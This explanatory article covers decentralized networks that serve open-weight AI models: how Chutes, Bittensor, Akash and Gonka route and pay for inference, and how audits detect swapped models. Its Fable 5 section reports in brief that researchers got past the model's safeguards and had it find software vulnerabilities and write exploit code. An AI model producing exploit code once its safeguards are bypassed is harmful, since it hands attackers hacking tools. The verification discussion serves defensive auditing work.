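# Decentralized and permissionless networks for serving open-weight AI models

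## What is a permissionless inference network?

A permissionless inference network is a group of computers that run AI models for strangers on request. The computers' owners do not need to know or trust one another. They usually earn a cryptocurrency for the work, and the network usually keeps its accounts on a blockchain. Supporters promote these networks as AI that no company or government can switch off.

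Permissionless inference networks serve open-weight models. A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep this file on their own servers. Others, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (with Qwen) and Moonshot AI (with Kimi), publish it, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. The main difficulty is getting suitable hardware. Judging by its name, one recent Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.4 terabytes of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), which requires a rack of data-center equipment rather than a gaming PC.

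Most people rent access to an open-weight model from a host, a company that keeps the model loaded on its own GPUs and answers requests over the internet. Akamai, a large US network company, is a typical host. It offers a curated catalogue of open-weight models and an interface for sending requests, and it charges by the amount of text processed. The customer gets a secret key and attaches it to every request.

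The host can also revoke a customer's access by disabling that key, after which the customer's requests return errors. Doubleword's *Terms of Service* state that customers of the inference company may need an account and credentials, and that the company can suspend or restrict their access. A 2024 version of Inference.ai's *terms of service* allows suspension without prior notice when the company cannot collect its fees. Losing access is inconvenient for someone using an open-weight model, but they can usually switch to another host that has the same model file. They can do the same if a host drops the model for everyone or shuts down. With a closed model, there may be no other host, since the developer controls every copy.

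### The parts

Doing the host's job without a single host takes several separate roles. The bookkeeping sits on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers store and update under common rules, so that no one keeper can rewrite it alone. Block producers decide which transactions enter the ledger next. A token is a unit of value on that ledger, and people can trade it for ordinary money. (AI engineers also use "token" for the fragments of words that a model reads and writes; "text token" avoids the confusion.)

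Many networks create new tokens on a schedule and pay them to participants as "emissions." The best-known of these networks is Bittensor, whose token is TAO. In *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*, Moore (2025) expected its daily emissions to drop from about 7,200 TAO to 3,600. Participants may also lock up tokens, called "stake," either to gain voting or scoring weight or as a deposit they can lose.

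A node operator owns a machine that serves requests. Akash calls this person a provider, and Bittensor calls them a miner. *Mining*, Bittensor's official guide, describes a miner as a cryptographic key registered on a subnet, which is a separate market with its own task. Bittensor's blockchain handles registration, contact details and eviction, while each subnet's software defines what counts as work. The AI model runs on ordinary GPUs outside the blockchain.

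Scoring validators grade the work of node operators. The grades determine the operators' pay, so a scoring validator can cut a machine's income by giving it a lower grade. Many blockchains also call their block producers "validators", but block producers have a different power, which is that they can leave a payment out of the ledger.

The gateway is the website or programming interface that takes a customer's request and passes it to a machine. Whoever runs it can cut people off. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent case in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts, sent the prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use the secrets. After the results came out, OpenRouter, a gateway that handles roughly 25 trillion text tokens a day, disconnected three providers. It did this by no longer sending them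 customers, without touching their GPUs.

### Three kinds of network

Gonka, Morpheus, and the Bittensor subnets Chutes and Targon are token-incentivized inference networks. The buyer names a model and sends a prompt, a node operator's machine returns a response, and the operator earns tokens, some or all of them newly issued.

Akash and io.net are GPU marketplaces, where the buyer rents a machine and installs their own software, which can include an open-weight model, so nobody needs to have listed the model first. The drawback is that the buyer has to do the host's technical work. If someone else does it for them, the result looks a lot like an ordinary host. For example, Akash Network had terms online in early 2026 for a service with user accounts that may spread requests over several independent providers. The service comes with no guarantee of uninterrupted access because the GPUs belong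 to third parties. Hosts and marketplaces also overlap in the other direction, since Chutes also sells GPU time by the second for private deployments.

Volunteer swarms such as Petals and AI Horde run on donated machines. Petals splits a large model so that each volunteer holds a few of its layers, and a request passes from machine to machine. AI Horde hands each request to one volunteer. Neither pays its volunteers in a tradable token. They follow earlier projects such as Folding@home and SETI@home, which spread scientific calculations over home computers. Singh, Lu and colleagues argue in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that those earlier projects lacked sophisticated incentives and ways to verify the work, and that scientific computing may not need strict privacy. People's prompts often do need it. Token payments are an attempt to address the lack of incentives. In March 2026, Nvidia's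 chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of "a modern version of folding@home", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Top AI Shutdown Turns Into Bittensor's Biggest Pump In Months*, but he was responding to a description of a training run on another Bittensor subnet, not an inference service.

Of these projects, Chutes has the clearest recent evidence of activity. In mid-November 2026, its website listed current open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K2.7 Code, with prices and an address for sending requests. Bittensor as a whole was also active, with more than 70 subnet teams, including Chutes, attending a conference in Montreal in late September, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). The tokens of Akash and Morpheus were trading in June, but a token can keep trading long after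 its service has stopped. It is unconfirmed whether Akash, Morpheus, Targon, Gonka, io.net, Petals or AI Horde were answering requests in late 2026.

### Permission to do what?

"Decentralized" and "permissionless" mean different things, though people often use them as synonyms. Singh and colleagues describe decentralization in terms of dependence, comparing decentralized AI with the internet, where big companies help but the whole does not rely on them to function. A permissionless network is one that anyone can join without asking. A network can spread its work over thousands of machines and still have a single operator that decides who joins.

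Joining can also mean supplying GPUs, buying inference or adding a model, and a network may treat each of these differently. Chutes does.

A permissionless inference network is mostly open to suppliers. Chutes' *Security/Integrity* describes its miners as "anonymous and permissionless", and a GPU owner joins by paying Bittensor's registration fee. Staying is harder than joining. Chutes' *Confidential compute for AI inference* describes a monitoring service that can challenge miners at any moment, for instance to compute a digital fingerprint of a random slice of the model file. A miner that fails or doesn't respond is removed automatically. The word "permissionless" still fits because no person has to approve miners.

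A bigger exception is that outside companies may serve some of the models on Chutes from their own infrastructure. Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026) allow this for any model without a TEE label, while labelled models run on machines that the network's own node operators supply. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. Of the ten models that Chutes featured on its front page in mid-November, six had no such label, including GLM-5.3 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen. So a customer who picks one of the biggest models on a decentralized service may well be getting the answer from a conventional host.

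Buyers need permission to use Chutes, as is usual for inference services. They must have an account with Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware corporation that screens customers and can suspend them, much as Doubleword can.

Adding a model is only partly permissionless. Chutes' *Documentation* invites users to deploy custom models, and the company does not review these deployments, though it may remove them. According to *Chutes Unlocks Affordable, Collaborative AI Deployment* in TAO Daily, an outlet that promotes Bittensor, new deployments carry a one-time fee and start out private. Publishing requires an account, so anyone the company bars as a buyer can't publish either. Ordinary hosts such as Akamai also let customers deploy custom models.

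Promotional writing often fails to distinguish these permissions. Moore, who writes for the asset manager Grayscale, describes Bittensor as a network where "anyone can create, train, and access AI". But only people who pass a US company's screening can get access through Chutes's own gateway.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Interest in these networks jumped in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released a new AI model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defense. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign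 employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available.

The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was minor because, in its own tests, several weaker models could do the same.

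Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 starting June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its latest model to vetted partners.

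Traders had reacted long before that. TAO rose as much as 30% within twelve hours of the shutdown and about 39% over the following days, to nearly $283, according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*. By June 18 it had fallen to about $236, losing more than half of that gain. It was still up 11% on the week, while Akash's token had gained 18%, Morpheus's had gained 16%, and bitcoin had slipped 0.8%. Some of these markets are tiny. Morpheus's tokens were worth about $20 million in total, so a 16% rise added less than $3 million. Prices also reflect traders' expectations, and these gains aren't evidence that more customers bought inference.

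Promoters argued that "the off switch cannot belong to one hand", as the TAO.com account put it in a post reported by Asianet Newsable. Jake Brukhman, whose investment firm CoinFund backs decentralized AI companies, told The Defiant that people's access to AI is "at will", meaning that a few companies and the government above them can withdraw it. That is hard to dispute as a description of what had just happened to Anthropic's customers.

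But Fable 5 is a poor example of what these networks can do about it, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are closed models. Anthropic has not published their weights, so miners on Bittensor or any other decentralized network could not have served either model during those nineteen days. Having several hosts didn't help either, since customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds also lost access.

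In June, a network could have offered a substitute. Brukhman pointed to Chinese labs, whose open-weight models score only a few percentage points below the best closed ones on public benchmarks. Jesus Rodriguez, founder of the crypto data firm Sentora, told The Defiant that the gap between decentralized models and the leading labs had widened. The two men may be talking about different models, since conventional labs make the strong open-weight models and the networks only run them. Anthropic's tests support Brukhman on the specific task behind the government's order. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities, and Chutes lists a coding version of it. However, Anthropic had an interest in showing that its own model was not unusual in this respect.

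The off-switch argument properly applies when a government orders the withdrawal of a model whose weights are already public, which did not happen in June. An ordinary host would presumably comply, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have a copy, and promoters claim that a permissionless network would keep serving it to strangers. Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto venture firm Dragonfly thinks running existing open-weight models privately and cheaply is about the most that crypto will contribute. He also worries that if the models got good enough, unstoppable access to cheap frontier AI without safeguards would give hostile states the same hacking tools as everyone else.

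## How do the networks match customers with GPUs and pay the owners?

A network can keep serving a model that ordinary hosts have dropped only if requests reach its machines and the owners have a reason to run them. On Chutes, one central server distributes the requests, and miners earn newly created tokens from Bittensor's blockchain. On Akash, customers choose a machine from competing offers and pay its owner through a blockchain account.

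### A request on Chutes

A new Chutes customer picks a username and receives a 32-character code that works as a password. The customer then adds money by card or by sending TAO or any subnet's token to a personal deposit address. Chutes converts the tokens to a balance in dollars. The customer then creates a secret key to attach to requests. Chutes uses the same request format as OpenAI, so a developer with a program written for OpenAI mostly needs to change just the address and the key.

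All text requests go to one address on Chutes' domain. A server that Chutes calls the "central validator and API server" relays each prompt to a machine that has the right model loaded. If that machine returns an error, the server tries another miner. If the model has no TEE label, the request may go to an outside company instead of a miner.

On Chutes, a miner's machine has to be ready before a request arrives. Chutes packages each model with the software that runs it, and calls the package a "chute". Miners use a program called Gepetto to choose which chutes to load, on which GPUs, and when to drop them. Chutes encourages miners to rewrite Gepetto, since choosing the right chutes is the main way to earn more than other miners. The first miner to get a chute answering requests also earns a bounty.

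Miners choose which models to offer, but the central server assigns customers to miners. The server also partly controls what miners can offer, because it builds and signs the software packages, and a chute can't start without its permission.

When the prompt arrives, a small program that Chutes places inside every package decrypts the traffic and passes the prompt to the model. The GPU generates the answer, which goes back to the customer encrypted. The model accepts connections only from inside the machine and requires a password, so only requests signed by the central server can reach it.

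Chutes' miners don't advertise a public address either. Bittensor lets miners publish their contact details on the blockchain, but Chutes tells its miners not to, because their machines open the connection to the central server themselves and a public address would only be a security risk. As a result, a customer who loses access to the gateway can't look up a miner on the blockchain and send it a prompt directly, even if the miner's GPUs are running with the model loaded.

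### One dispatcher and its auditors

Another validator could, in principle, run a rival dispatcher. Each miner's configuration file can list several validators, but by default it lists only Chutes' own. Miners on most subnets find validators automatically from the blockchain's public records, whereas Chutes miners have to add each one by hand. A rival would therefore need to build its own servers and persuade miners to change their settings.

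Chutes describes running a validator on its subnet as extremely complex and expensive, and hopes that most validators will instead lend Chutes their stake through a Bittensor feature called "child hotkeys". It is unconfirmed whether anyone besides Chutes runs a dispatcher for its miners.

Other validators can easily audit the central server's count of the work. They have good reason to, since the server also assigns the work and miners' pay depends on the count. Anyone can run the *Chutes auditor*, a tool from Rayon Labs, the team that published Chutes' early code. The central server publishes hourly files that list every request it handled, along with miners' errors and bounties. The auditor sends test requests, traces which miner answered each one, and checks that all of them appear in the published files.

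The auditor also compares the files with the miners' own counts. In sample output from around February 2025, one miner had counted 103,655 requests, while the central server had credited it with 108,817. Rayon Labs put the overall agreement at about 90% and attributed the gap to miners' counters, which reset to zero after a restart. The auditor also recalculates each miner's share of the pay from seven days of files. For one miner, it calculated a share of 8.94%, compared with 8.96% on the blockchain.

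These results come from the team whose server the tool is meant to check, and they are more than a year old. The method is still a reasonable way to catch a server that leaves out work a miner has done. It would be worse at catching a server that sends extra requests to a favored miner, because the extra work would appear in both the published files and the miner's own counts.

A validator can also use the auditor to score miners without running a dispatcher. But the auditor calculates those scores from the central server's files, so they aren't an independent assessment of the miners.

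### From work to a score

Chutes scores its miners on the previous seven days. According to its miner guide, the score is based on total compute time, including bounties. Chutes' *Scoring Metrics and Weights*, an undated page that may be out of date, gives a more detailed formula, in which computing work counts for 55% of the score, the number of successful requests for 25%, the variety of chutes that a miner runs for 15%, and the number of bounties for 5%.

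The formula measures "computing work" by more than hours. It uses the median speed across miners, so a machine can't earn more by answering slowly, and then multiplies the result by a factor for the type and number of GPUs. Failed requests earn nothing. If one wallet has several miners, only the highest-scoring one is eligible for rewards, but this rule doesn't stop someone from opening a second wallet.

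TAO Daily's more recent *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes Chutes as rewarding inference bandwidth only with proof of a TEE. This would fit with Chutes' use of outside companies for models without a TEE label.

### Yuma Consensus

Every validator on a subnet can submit its own scores, and Bittensor's blockchain has to turn them into one set of payments. Validators might be careless or favor miners that they secretly own. The rule for combining their scores is called Yuma Consensus, and all of Bittensor's subnets, including Chutes, have used it.

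Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners, and its influence depends on its stake. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the subnet's own tokens count in full toward stake, and staked TAO counts at 18%. By default, only the 128 validators with the most stake can score miners. The blockchain then calculates a consensus weight for each miner, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake matched or exceeded. It lowers any score above the consensus weight to that weight, which Bittensor calls "clipping", and leaves lower scores unchanged.

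Suppose that three validators hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the stake, and that they give a miner scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The first and third validators both gave at least 0.6, and together they hold 0.7 of the stake. Only the third gave a higher score, and it holds 0.2. The consensus weight is 0.6 because that is the highest score supported by more than half of the stake, so the blockchain cuts the third validator's score from 0.9 to 0.6.

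The miner's rank is the sum of the clipped scores, each multiplied by the validator's stake:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.57

Without clipping, it would have been 0.63.

A miner's share of the miners' pay is its rank divided by the sum of all the miners' ranks. If there is only one other miner, it gets the rest of the validators' scores, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which give it a consensus weight of 0.4 and a rank of 0.34. The first miner's share is then 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.34), or about 63%.

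Clipping barely matters in that example, since the first miner would also have gotten 63% without it, but it matters a lot when a validator cheats. Suppose the validator with 0.2 of the stake gives its entire score to a friend's miner that does no work, and the other two give that miner nothing. With a simple weighted average, the friend's miner would get 20% of the miners' pay. Under Yuma Consensus it gets nothing, because no score above zero has the support of half the stake.

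Cheaters benefit from the same arithmetic once they hold a majority of the stake. If they hold 0.6 of it and all give their full score to the friend's miner, that miner's consensus weight is 1. The honest validators' 0.4 is too little to support any score above zero for the miners they prefer, so the friend gets everything.

A minority of validators can also reduce a miner's rank by scoring it too low. If the smallest validator in the first example had given the miner 0 instead of 0.9, the consensus weight would still be 0.6, but the miner's rank would drop from 0.57 to 0.45. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a validator that does this loses rewards of its own.

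Those rewards work through "bonds", which are claims on the success of particular miners. Under the default settings, a validator's new bond with a miner is its share of that miner's rank. In the first example, the validators' shares are 53%, 26% and 21%, compared with 50%, 30% and 20% of the stake. The validator that gave the miner only 0.5 therefore gets less than its stake would suggest. The one that gave 0.9 isn't penalized on this miner, but it wasted 0.3 of its total score, which it could have given to other miners.

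A validator's pay is the sum of its bonds to miners, each multiplied by that miner's share of the miners' pay. Bonds change slowly because each update usually takes 10% from the new bond and 90% from the old one. This rewards validators who recognize a good miner before the others do. Subnet owners can turn on another setting that changes how the blockchain calculates bonds.

Bittensor's documentation says this system guarantees honesty if honest participants hold most of the stake and honest miners do enough of the useful work. In its simulations, honest validators with 70% of the stake kept their share only if honest miners provided more than 75% of the value. Subnet owners can't change the one-half threshold, called *kappa*, because the governance of the whole network sets it.

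The bigger problem for Chutes is that Yuma Consensus works by comparing independent judgments. Validators that lend their stake to Chutes' central server don't judge separately, and those that score from its published files will nearly always give the same scores as the server. If the files were wrong, clipping wouldn't help, because the majority would support the wrong scores. Other validators could use the published files and the auditor's test requests to notice the error, but they would then have to base their scores on something other than the central server's data.

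Bittensor may soon make this kind of arrangement official. It describes an upcoming option, "Null Consensus", that would base miners' pay on the validator with the most stake, without seeking agreement among validators. Subnets would have to opt in.

### Where the new tokens go

Yuma Consensus divides the pay within a subnet. Before that, Bittensor has to decide how much each subnet gets.

Bittensor uses TAO and a separate token for each subnet, which it calls "alpha". The blockchain creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, now that the halving Moore expected has taken place. The new TAO goes into a pool for each subnet, where people can exchange TAO for that subnet's alpha. Miners earn alpha and can sell it for TAO through the pool.

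The blockchain first divides TAO between subnets according to the market price of their alpha, with a larger share going to subnets with a higher price. It uses a moving average of the price so that a brief jump has little effect. It then reduces the share of any subnet that withholds pay from its miners, which owners can do by directing the rewards to their own keys. On July 27, 2026, 35 of the 128 subnets withheld all of their miners' pay, and another 32 withheld some of it, according to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)*.

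The last step favors the larger subnets. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) introduced it in July because subnets that nobody used were still collecting a slice of every block. It compares each subnet's share with that of the subnet in 32nd place, using this formula:

fraction kept = 1 / (1 + (share of 32nd subnet / subnet's own share)³)

The 32nd subnet keeps half of its share. A subnet twice as large keeps 89%, and one half as large keeps 11%. The blockchain then scales the results so that they add up to the full amount. In a preview that Bittensor calculated from August data, Chutes was the largest recipient.

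These rules have changed often. Before February 2025, the 64 validators with the most staked TAO set the subnets' shares, according to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*. After that, the shares depended on the market price of each subnet's token. From November 2025 to June 2026, they depended on how much TAO people were staking in each subnet or withdrawing from it, and then they were based on price again, according to Learn Bittensor's *Emission*. None of these rules is based directly on the number of requests a subnet has answered. Chutes' miners compete with each other on work, while Chutes competes with other subnets on the price of its token.

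The standard division gives 18% of a subnet's new alpha to its owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and the people who stake with them. Targon, another inference subnet, creates 360 alpha for its participants in each standard payment period of about 72 minutes. The owner gets 64.8, the miners share 147.6, and the validators and stakers share another 147.6. Yuma Consensus then determines how much of the miners' 147.6 each miner receives.

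Since an upgrade in October 2026, Bittensor has let a subnet's owner change the division once a week. The owner can take between 0% and 33%, validators can get at most 50%, and miners must get at least 33%. Whether Chutes has kept the standard division is unconfirmed.

Payment happens only at the end of each period, so a miner that loses its place on the subnet partway through gets nothing for its work since the last payment. If no miner earns a score during a period, validators receive the miners' share as well as their own.

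### Renting a machine on Akash

Akash customers order machines through its blockchain, and no central server hands out prompts. To run an open-weight model, a customer writes a specification of the machine they need, including the GPUs, memory and storage, and the most they will pay. They publish the order on the blockchain and put down a deposit. The deposit goes into escrow, an account that pays out according to the blockchain's rules, so neither the customer nor the provider can simply take the money.

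Providers run software that watches for new orders and bids on the ones they can fill. This is a reverse auction, in which sellers compete by offering lower prices. The customer can accept any bid and might pay more for a provider with a good record. Accepting a bid creates a lease, which is a public record of who is renting what from whom and at what price.

The customer then sends the full instructions directly to the provider, outside the blockchain. The instructions specify the software to run, which can download an open-weight model when it starts. Providers bid on an order for hardware, so they don't need to know which model the customer will run. The chosen provider could find out from the instructions, though, and might object.

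Once the model is running, the customer gets an address for it and can send prompts straight to the machine. With each new block, the network pays the machine's owner from the customer's deposit in escrow. If the machine costs $2 an hour and the customer has deposited $10, the lease ends after five hours unless the customer adds more money.

Either side can end the lease early. A customer who does so gets back the rest of the deposit, and a provider who does so keeps the payment for the hours already served. If the provider ends it, the customer has to place a new order and load the model again somewhere else, which could take a while for a model of several hundred gigabytes. Revocation by a single node operator therefore interrupts the customer's service, but it doesn't shut the customer out of the network as long as other providers have suitable GPUs and are willing to bid.

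### Buying output or renting the machine

A Chutes customer pays for the text they send and receive, while an Akash customer pays for every hour of the lease, even if they send no prompts.

For occasional use, buying output is much cheaper than renting GPUs, because many customers share the same GPUs. A customer on Akash would have to rent enough GPUs to run the whole model, and few providers may have enough to spare for the largest models. Renting makes more sense for someone who can keep the GPUs busy, or who needs a model or setting that Chutes doesn't offer.

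The two approaches also differ in who can interrupt the service. A Chutes customer depends on the central server but not on any one miner, because the server can retry a failed request with another miner. An Akash customer depends on their chosen provider for the length of the lease. They also need the blockchain to record the order and the lease, but no company has to relay their prompts.

Akash providers earn mainly from payments that customers place in escrow, so a machine that nobody rents earns little or nothing. Bittensor keeps issuing new tokens whether or not customers pay, and miners compete for them.

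### Gonka's design

Gonka, like Chutes, sells model output rather than access to machines. Its node operators earn influence by proving how much computing power they have. The network was designed to work without a central dispatcher or stake-based scoring.

They do this in short, timed contests. Every operator runs a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with randomly generated parameters. The parameters change with each contest, so nobody can prepare answers in advance. Operators search for inputs that produce a rare kind of output, much as bitcoin miners search for rare numbers, and those with more GPUs find more of these inputs. The number of valid results an operator finds sets its weight until the next contest.

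That weight gives the operator votes in producing blocks and affects how much work and how many new tokens the operator receives. A customer can send a request to one of the operators, who passes it to another chosen at random, with stronger machines more likely to be picked. Other operators then repeat a sample of the work to check it.

In this design, any of several operators could act as the gateway, so a customer turned away by one could try another. GPUs don't answer prompts while they are running a random network for the contests. The contests also tie control of the ledger to hardware, so an operator who buys a large share of Gonka's GPUs gains votes as well as income. A Chutes miner who buys a large share of that network's GPUs gains only income.

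## How can a customer tell that the promised model was run?

A customer usually can't tell from the answer alone, because small models write fluent text too. They cost far less to run, so a node operator can charge for a large model, run a small one and keep the difference. Chutes scores miners mostly on the amount of work they do, so a miner who swaps the model without being caught looks productive.

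*NanoZK* (2026), a proposal for mathematical proofs of inference, points out that the main deterrent to cheating by an ordinary host is its contract with the customer. An anonymous miner has no such contract and, unlike an unpaid volunteer, can make money by cheating. Bitcoin also pays strangers, but Lin and Zhang (2026) explain in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* why its method of checking their work doesn't carry over to language models. A bitcoin miner makes an enormous number of guesses to find a valid block, and anyone can check the winning guess with a single calculation. The obvious way to check a language model's answer, however, is to run the model again, which takes about as much computation as the first run.

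*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways an operator can also alter the service without switching to another model. The operator can quantize the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory, with some loss of quality. They can also remove some of the parameters or add a hidden instruction to the prompt, for example to advertise a product. A customer who rents a machine on Akash has less to worry about because they install the model themselves, although someone else still controls the hardware.

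### How often do sellers swap models?

The clearest measurements come from a different market, that of "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three popular ones in detail.

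One study tested eight models on each of three services, for 24 combinations. It sent a fixed set of questions to each and used a tool called LLMmap to compare the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In another three, the closest match was the right model, but the replies were unusually far from those of the official service.

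Some of the mismatches look like cost cutting. On two of the services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two services also seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its cheaper non-reasoning one. But in four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller has no obvious reason to do that, so those cases may not be fraud.

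To measure LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six services, three honest and three that swapped the model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest samples and missed 5% of the swaps. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false alarm, far fewer than 11. A second test, which compares the statistical pattern of the answers, wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%.

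Passing the fingerprint test doesn't guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers, even though LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three. The cause of the lower scores is unclear.

How often node operators on Chutes, Gonka or similar networks swap models is unconfirmed. The shadow APIs mostly resell closed models, so their rate of swapping may not apply to these networks. But they also sell a named model to customers who can't see which model is running, and four of the six tests of DeepSeek's open-weight models showed a mismatch.

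Customers could try tests like these themselves, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Tests based on the text of the answers need many questions and miss subtle substitutions. A dishonest seller can also try to recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model.

With an open-weight model, an auditor can do a stronger check by running the same model file on the same prompt and comparing the results, which an outsider can't do with a closed model like GPT-5.

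### Replaying a random sample

The simplest check is to have a second machine repeat the request, as in Gonka's design.

Two runs of the promised model can give different answers to the same prompt. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random. A network can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token or by using the same random seed for both runs. Even then, different GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A tiny difference can change one token, and everything after it may then change.

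Lin and Zhang tested whether answers repeat exactly on BeeNet, a small inference network that issues no crypto token and whose operator says it audits by replaying requests. They sent 16 requests to two models with random sampling turned off, and each model's answers were identical word for word. All the requests were labeled with the same GPU type, so the test is weak evidence about networks with mixed hardware.

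Replaying every request would roughly double the cost of the service. A network that replays only a few has to make the penalty large enough that cheating still isn't worth the risk.

### How many audits are enough?

Lin and Zhang propose the Open Inference Market, a design in which the network holds back a node operator's pay for several days. The network uses a public random number to choose which jobs to audit, and that number appears only after the operator has delivered the answer. If an audit shows that the operator cheated, the operator loses all the pay the network still holds.

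A worker who cares only about money won't cheat on a job if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

Here *p* is the probability of an audit, and *d* is the probability that an audit detects cheating. *B* is any deposit the worker has made, *E* is their unpaid earnings, and *g* is what they save by cheating on that job. Lin and Zhang assume *g* is no more than the payment for the job, because an honest worker whose costs exceeded the payment would lose money.

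Now take an established worker with no deposit. If the worker does *n* jobs a day at a price of *r* each, and the network holds the pay for *W* days, the unpaid earnings are *r × n × W*. Setting the gain equal to the full price *r* gives:

p × d × r × n × W ≥ r

The price cancels out. Rearranging the rest gives the number of audits per day, which is *p × n*:

p × n ≥ 1 / (d × W)

With a seven-day window and a detection rate of 0.9, the minimum audit rate is 1 / (0.9 × 7), or about 0.16 audits a day. Lin and Zhang double this for safety to 0.32, or roughly one audit every three days.

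The right-hand side doesn't include the number of jobs, so a busy worker needs no more audits than a quiet one. A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day at 0.1 cents each has $14 in unpaid earnings. At 0.32 audits a day, the network checks about one job in 6,300. Cheating on one job saves at most 0.1 cents, while the expected loss is $14 × 0.9 / 6,300, or 0.2 cents.

New workers have almost nothing to lose, so the network has to audit them more heavily. It would check each of a worker's first two jobs, with the rate falling to about 2% by the hundredth. A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day would have about 21 jobs replayed before a week of earnings had built up. A cheat who came back under a new name would face the same checks. The required deposit is about a ninth of the price of one job, so someone with a single GPU and no savings could join.

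### Why false accusations break the scheme

An audit can also wrongly judge an honest job to be cheating. Lin and Zhang call the share of honest jobs misjudged this way the "false-flag rate". They assume that honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income to these errors.

Even a 1% false-flag rate is too high. At the minimum of 0.16 audits a day, an honest worker would face a false accusation about once every 630 days and lose seven days of earnings each time, or 1.1% of income overall.

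Changing the settings doesn't help. If the network audited less often, honest workers would lose less, but cheating would pay. If it held the pay for 14 days instead of seven, it could halve the number of audits, but each false accusation would cost twice as much. The loss would still be 1.1%. In general, the scheme can work only if:

false-flag rate / detection rate ≤ tolerated loss / gain from cheating

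If the tolerated loss is 1% of income, the gain from cheating is 100% of the job's price, and the detection rate is 0.9, the false-flag rate can be at most 0.9%. The safety factor doubles the number of audits to 0.32 a day, which also doubles the number of false accusations, so the false-flag rate would need to be 0.45% or less. Appeals and human review could help.

The derivation is sound given its assumptions, but it uses example values rather than measured ones for the detection and false-flag rates. It also assumes that auditors don't collude with workers, that whoever holds the money pays out honestly, and that a cheat gains only by saving on computation. A cheat who also sells customers' prompts could gain more than the price of the job.

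Bittensor pays miners about every 72 minutes, so a miner never has much unpaid income to lose. If losing that income were the only penalty for cheating, the same formula would require about 44 audits a day per miner. Miners can also lose their place on the subnet and the income they would have earned there, which should deter many of them, but that loss is harder to estimate.

### Comparing the numbers inside the model

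Even a 1% rate of false accusations can ruin the scheme, so auditors need a more reliable test than comparing words. One option is to compare activations, the numbers a model calculates on the way to its answer. A different model produces very different activations, while running the same model on a different GPU changes them only slightly.

This also reduces the GPU time an audit takes. A model generates text one token at a time, and the GPU has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each token. An auditor already has the finished answer and can run all of it through the model in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a training run that used untrusted machines to generate text, puts such audits at up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The auditor still needs enough GPUs to hold the whole model.

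INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC, a method Ong and colleagues developed. After every 32 text tokens, the node operator takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, because rounding errors affect large numbers least. The operator then calculates a polynomial that passes through these values and sends its coefficients as a fingerprint. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the last-layer activations of a small Llama model.

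The auditor runs the prompt and answer through the model and compares the 128 values. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits. The answer fails the audit if more than 38 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much.

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with small and mid-sized models, two types of GPU and three versions of the software that runs part of the model. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while answers from the wrong model had at least 125 and answers produced under a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67. TOPLOC also caught every operator who used 16-bit numbers instead of the promised 32-bit ones.

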